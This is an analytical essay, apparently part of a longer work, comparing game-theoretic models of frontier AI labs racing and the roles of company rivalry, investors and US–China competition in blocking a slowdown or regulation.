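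safety = µ / (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and µ is the range of possible skill, which is large when skill matters more than taking risks. If the formula gives more than 1, every team is fully safe. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity makes two teams fully safe but leaves five with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

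Nothing in this formula depends on nationality. Musk's distrust of Google would count as enmity just as a government's fear of another government would.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values of µ and e, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own skill, and stays at 67 percent if each also learns the other's. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader takes risks when it sees a rival close behind. Labs in 2026 can see one another's test scores within days of a release, so they are closer to the cases with the higher risk.

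Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar result about the number of firms. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them and, like the reluctant labs in Richardson's equations, they would all prefer that nobody raced.

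### How much faster three labs go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimated how much rivalry speeds up AI development. He modeled three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, spends a fixed 5 percent on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability.

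A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning it.

Suppose one of three labs finishes a month later than planned while the other two keep their dates. The delay reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 percent because the money comes later, and by another 2.5 percent because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. It lowers the risk only at that lab's own site, which is a third of the reduction the industry would get if all three waited. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if a month's wait by everyone would cut the danger by three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. If the labs decided together, a cut of 0.25 percent would be enough, because one of them would win the prize whatever the date. A racing lab therefore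 needs a reduction in danger 33 times as large to accept a month's delay.

Gan calculated the results for two levels of danger. The takeoff length in the second row of the last column follows from his formula for arrival dates.

| | 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed | 25% chance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff with three racing labs | 18 months | 18 months |
| Takeoff under a common rule | 69 months | about 48 months |
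| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Share of computing spent on research under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Safety a racing lab demands for a month's delay, relative to the common rule | 33 times | 6.9 times |

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, and set the value of a head start so that they would choose that share. The model therefore can't show that real labs race at this speed. Its results are the 69 months and the 6 percent, and the finding that impatience and the risk labs impose on one another cannot explain such a fast race without the prize.

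A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points when the danger is 75 percent, and by 21 points when it is 25 percent. Gan attributes about 65 percent of that reduction to the contest for the prize in the first case and 44 percent in the second, averaging over the order in which he removes the two causes. At the lower level of danger, the larger cause is that each lab ignores most of the risk it creates for the others.

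The common rule nearly halts research. The labs still finish because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, or nearly 3,000-fold growth in 69 months. Real labs buy new chips with money from investors and customers, who might not provide it to companies that had almost stopped improving their models. Under a milder rule, which delays the labs by at most 12 months, takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 47 percent.

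If only one lab adopts the near-halt, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement from a rule for every lab. Devoting more computing power to safety alone also helps less than one would expect. If every lab raises that share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs feel safe enough to raise research to 75 percent, so the risk falls only to 54 percent. This is why Gan expects the White House Accord, which covers audits but not pace, to have little effect on speed.

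Publishing everything would work better in this model. If each lab shared its discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. DeepSeek published its methods with R1, and American labs copied them without slowing down, but one lab's publication is far from the complete and immediate sharing Gan has in mind. His remedy would also be hard to combine with competition between states, since foreign labs could read the same papers.

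### Companies that can see each other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked what would make such a pause possible for two firms. In their model, each firm improves its technology until it stops for good. A disaster becomes more likely as the technology advances, and it would end both firms' profits.

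Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3 percent while its rival stands still. The firm continues until the monthly risk of disaster exceeds 3 percent. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point. Each knows that if it stops there, the other will stop too, because continuing alone would not be worth the risk. A company with no rival would usually stop earlier because it would gain less from improving, so competition carries the technology further, up to that limit.

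The limit disappears if a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped. Racing forever then becomes a stable outcome, and it is certain to end in disaster. The same happens when each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, the result can be either an immediate stop or a race to disaster. Faster detection can even make things worse for a while, because a firm that will soon learn of its rival's stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

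Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases danger does not necessarily conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's result, because the two models concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close their rivals are and cannot change their minds afterwards, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond after learning whether a rival has stopped. On this reasoning, publishing test scores could intensify a race, while verified reports of a pause could ease it.

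The same two economists extended the idea in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances steadily, and there is no danger as long as neither firm's technology gets ahead of it. Firms that stay level with it are pacing. Suppose that racing instead of pacing adds 4 percent a month to a firm's own profits and takes 2 percent from its rival's, so that each gains 2 percent a month when both race. The outcome then depends on how dangerous racing is:

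- If racing carries a risk below 2 percent a month, both firms prefer a race to lasting restraint, and they race.
- If the risk is between 2 and 4 percent, both would rather pace, but neither wants to pace if the other keeps racing. Either outcome can last.
- If the risk is above 4 percent, a firm gains by pacing for a time even against a rival that never does, so a permanent race is no longer stable.

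The middle range is closest to what the chief executives say about themselves, and it is also where secrecy matters. Labs use new models internally before they release them, and a firm that secretly races during that interval gains a lead before its rival can respond. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for about four months, from February to June 2026. If pacing means half of full speed, a lab that secretly raced for four months would be ahead by two months of full-speed progress when its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing in the middle range survives only if the interval is short enough. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten that interval.

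Both firms in this model agree about how dangerous the technology is, but real executives and politicians disagree widely. A lab that believes the risk is below 2 percent will race whatever its rival says, and better monitoring would only confirm that it is racing. According to the paper, the results might also apply to the United States and China. The equations work the same way for any two players, so they can't show which rivalry is driving the real race.

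### What companies did without states, 2015–2024

Most steps in the companies' race before 2025 can be explained without involving a government. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI so that someone other than Google would build AI first. Amodei left OpenAI over how its leaders ran it. OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because of a rumour about Anthropic, and ChatGPT alarmed Google. All of these companies were American or had an American parent. In China, DeepSeek's low prices set off a price war in 2024 among companies that answered to the same government.

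The clearest exception in the early records is an article on China's AI plan that Musk forwarded in 2017, but he was already comparing OpenAI with Google by then.

Governments became more important from 2022, first through export controls. That October, weeks before ChatGPT's release, the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic also says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. It has a commercial interest in the controls, since DeepSeek and Moonshot compete with it for customers, but it has also given up sales for the same cause. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere whose majority owners are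 based in China.

Export controls should weaken rivalry between Chinese and American labs, because a Chinese lab that is short of chips puts less pressure on American ones. Moonshot, for example, had to turn away new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3. The controls did not reduce competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which kept releasing models as fast as before.

Government contracts have been a smaller influence. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full $200 million would equal about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Contracts may matter more for prestige and political connections than for money.

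Data-centre policy could do more, because electricity limits how quickly every lab can grow. President Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate at the White House in January 2025. In March 2026 his administration asked Congress to speed up permits so that AI developers could build or buy their own power supplies, according to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Faster permits help all the labs at once, so the growth they cause is not a reaction by one lab to another. The request also came after the companies had planned their largest projects.

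This history shows that companies could start racing without rivalry between states, but not that they could have kept racing without it, because governments were involved in electricity, chips and permits by the time the race became expensive enough to depend on them.

### Rivalry between companies is enough

On one view, the companies would race just as hard without rivalry between states. The history up to 2022 supports this, as do theoretical models in which firms race with no state pushing them. Many of the rewards are private, so a lab that fell behind would still lose customers, researchers and investors. Even if no government treated it as a contest, commercial competition could also spread to companies in other countries, as it did when DeepSeek's releases alarmed Meta.

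The models leave out every government, including those that might act as regulators, which weakens this view. In them, companies keep racing when nobody can impose a common rule. But if the United States and China stopped competing, both governments would still have the power to regulate. Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, lists industries in which American companies compete under some form of outside supervision, including aviation, securities and nuclear power. Companies in these industries still compete, but their rivalry can't push safety below a legal minimum.

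Supervision often comes late, however. The US securities industry accepted its regulators after the crash of 1929, and nuclear utilities created a joint safety body after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. So the companies might race for years before a government intervened. If Gan's 18-month takeoff is anywhere near right, a race of several years may last through the whole takeoff.

### It is enough only while investors pay

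On this view, the companies' race is real but would end if customers and investors stopped funding it, because companies can't raise taxes as states can. In Richardson's equations, a self-sustaining race becomes stable once the fatigue term exceeds the reaction term, and a shortage of funding raises the fatigue term.

Most of the models above leave this out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pay nothing to develop their technology, and in Gan's, labs receive more computing power every month whether or not anyone wants to fund it. Ferguson, by contrast, counts the capacity of capital markets among the limits on the race, since spending could reach $9 trillion in the next five years. That would average $1.8 trillion a year, about two and a half times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026. Investors had already become more cautious by the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI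 struggled to raise money.

Companies that run out of money can close or merge, and fewer competitors should mean a slower race. In Gan's baseline, takeoff with three labs lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. With two labs, takeoff lasts 28 months and the chance falls to 53 percent. With four, it lasts under 15 months and the chance rises to 81 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation can help in some circumstances. But a merger helps only if it joins two competing labs. When xAI became part of SpaceX, the number of frontier labs stayed the same and xAI gained a richer owner.

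A loss of investors' confidence would hurt some companies more than others, so it might not end the race. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside money, while Google and Meta can pay for much of their research from advertising. If OpenAI and Anthropic failed, Google and Meta would still be competing, and they could buy the failed labs' chips and hire their staff at a discount. Anthropic's suppliers would also lose hundreds of billions of dollars in expected payments if it failed, so they might lend it more money to keep it going.

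A government might also rescue a failing lab. Washington, for example, could offer loans or large contracts if it believed that losing a leading lab would help China. No government has had to make that choice, but the possibility makes a financial crash less certain to end the race when states are competing.

### Companies start the race and states block the brake

On the third view, companies race for their own reasons, and a government that could stop them refuses to because it fears falling behind another state. Ferguson describes two races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He argues that détente between Washington and Beijing would reduce the need for what he calls "mafia-like behavior" by the leading American companies. Judging by the models, the benefit would be narrower. Détente could make governments more willing to restrain the companies,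 but it wouldn't remove the companies' own reasons to race.

The best evidence for this view is Trump's response to Amodei's essay of 12 September. The next day, reporters asked Trump whether the industry needed stricter regulation or a slower pace. He answered that America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He had given a similar reason in May, when he postponed an order creating a voluntary system for reviewing new models. He said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that". In June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release.

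His refusal matters because several of Amodei's proposals depend on the government. Companies that agree among themselves to limit their pace risk breaking competition law, and only a law could bind a company that refused to join.

The argument about China has the same form as Altman's argument for founding OpenAI, with China in Google's place. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that disputes the argument, summarizes it as if we don't build it, they will. The argument's strength depends partly on the size of the American lead. By Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, Anthropic's best model was 5.2 points ahead of Moonshot's, the best from a Chinese lab. At the usual pace of improvement, 14 points a year, that is a lead of about four and a half months. If American labs halved their pace and Chinese labs kept theirs, the lead would last about nine months.

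If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs probably would too, because part of their pace comes from copying American methods and there would be fewer new ones to copy. The American lead could also survive a slowdown if export controls kept Chinese labs short of chips. Amodei relies on a similar argument when he writes that coordinated pacing could buy time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI".

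The argument also depends on how bad a government thinks a foreign rival's victory would be compared with a catastrophe. Suppose the government could impose Gan's milder rule, under which a 12-month delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, and that the rival could win only if the government imposed it. A government that thinks the rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe should reject the rule if it expects the delay to give the rival more than about a 53 percent chance of winning. If it thinks the victory would be half as bad, it should accept the rule even if the rival were certain to win. The rule becomes less attractive if the rival's research could also cause a catastrophe, since a domestic delay doesn't remove that risk.

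Trump doesn't need to make such a calculation, because he doesn't accept that there is much danger. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a conference that fears about AI were "a hoax" and that robots were not going to take over the world. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero will refuse to slow down even if racing offers only a small advantage. So although Trump cites China, he might have refused anyway, and his refusal fits the third view only in part.

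There are signs that rivalry with China has had some effect on US AI policy beyond Trump's own opinions. American state legislatures, which don't conduct foreign policy, considered around 370 AI-related measures in 2026, and Republican-led chambers introduced nearly a third of them. Ferguson cites polling in which almost 80 percent of Trump's voters wanted more regulation of AI. Yet the White House asked Congress to block state laws that conflict with the "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". The federal government therefore used international competition as a reason to prevent regulation that voters and politicians at home wanted. The comparison between state and federal policy is imperfect, since many of the state measures concern matters such as children's safety and wouldn't slow the development of new models.

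The European Union, which has only one notable AI lab, has regulated AI more than the United States has. That fits the idea that a government regulates more readily when it isn't trying to lead in AI. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that Europe had fewer companies with money to lose from regulation and money to spend on lobbying.

Companies also help spread the argument about China, which makes it harder to treat rivalry between states as a separate cause. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has raised more than $125 million in a year. It argues that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A company that wants to avoid regulation for commercial reasons can make this argument whether or not it worries about China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of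 Control* claims that Washington's policymakers and think tanks have come to see AI as a contest with a single winner, and warns that this idea could lead to conflict over Taiwan. If companies encouraged that idea, part of the obstacle to regulation comes from their own race.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, raised a different objection. He wrote that any company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down, and told such companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also argued that companies already had a selfish reason to be careful, because one whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous legal claims. He is right that no government prevented OpenAI or Anthropic from pausing in 2026.

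Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much legal liability could help. If each lab had to count all of the danger its research creates, instead of a third, research would fall from 50 to 3 percent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 33 percent, without any agreement between companies or states. Real liability would be weaker, because a company can't pay more than it is worth, and a catastrophe like the one in the model might leave no court to hear the claim. Courts or legislators would also have to impose strict liability, and they could hear the same argument about China.

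An agreement between Washington and Beijing would most clearly separate these views. If the two governments could verify each other's restraint and the United States still declined to regulate its labs, fear of China would not have been the main obstacle to regulation. If the United States instead imposed limits that the companies had been unable to agree on, the third view would look right. If the race slowed only when lenders withdrew, whatever governments did, that would favour the second view.
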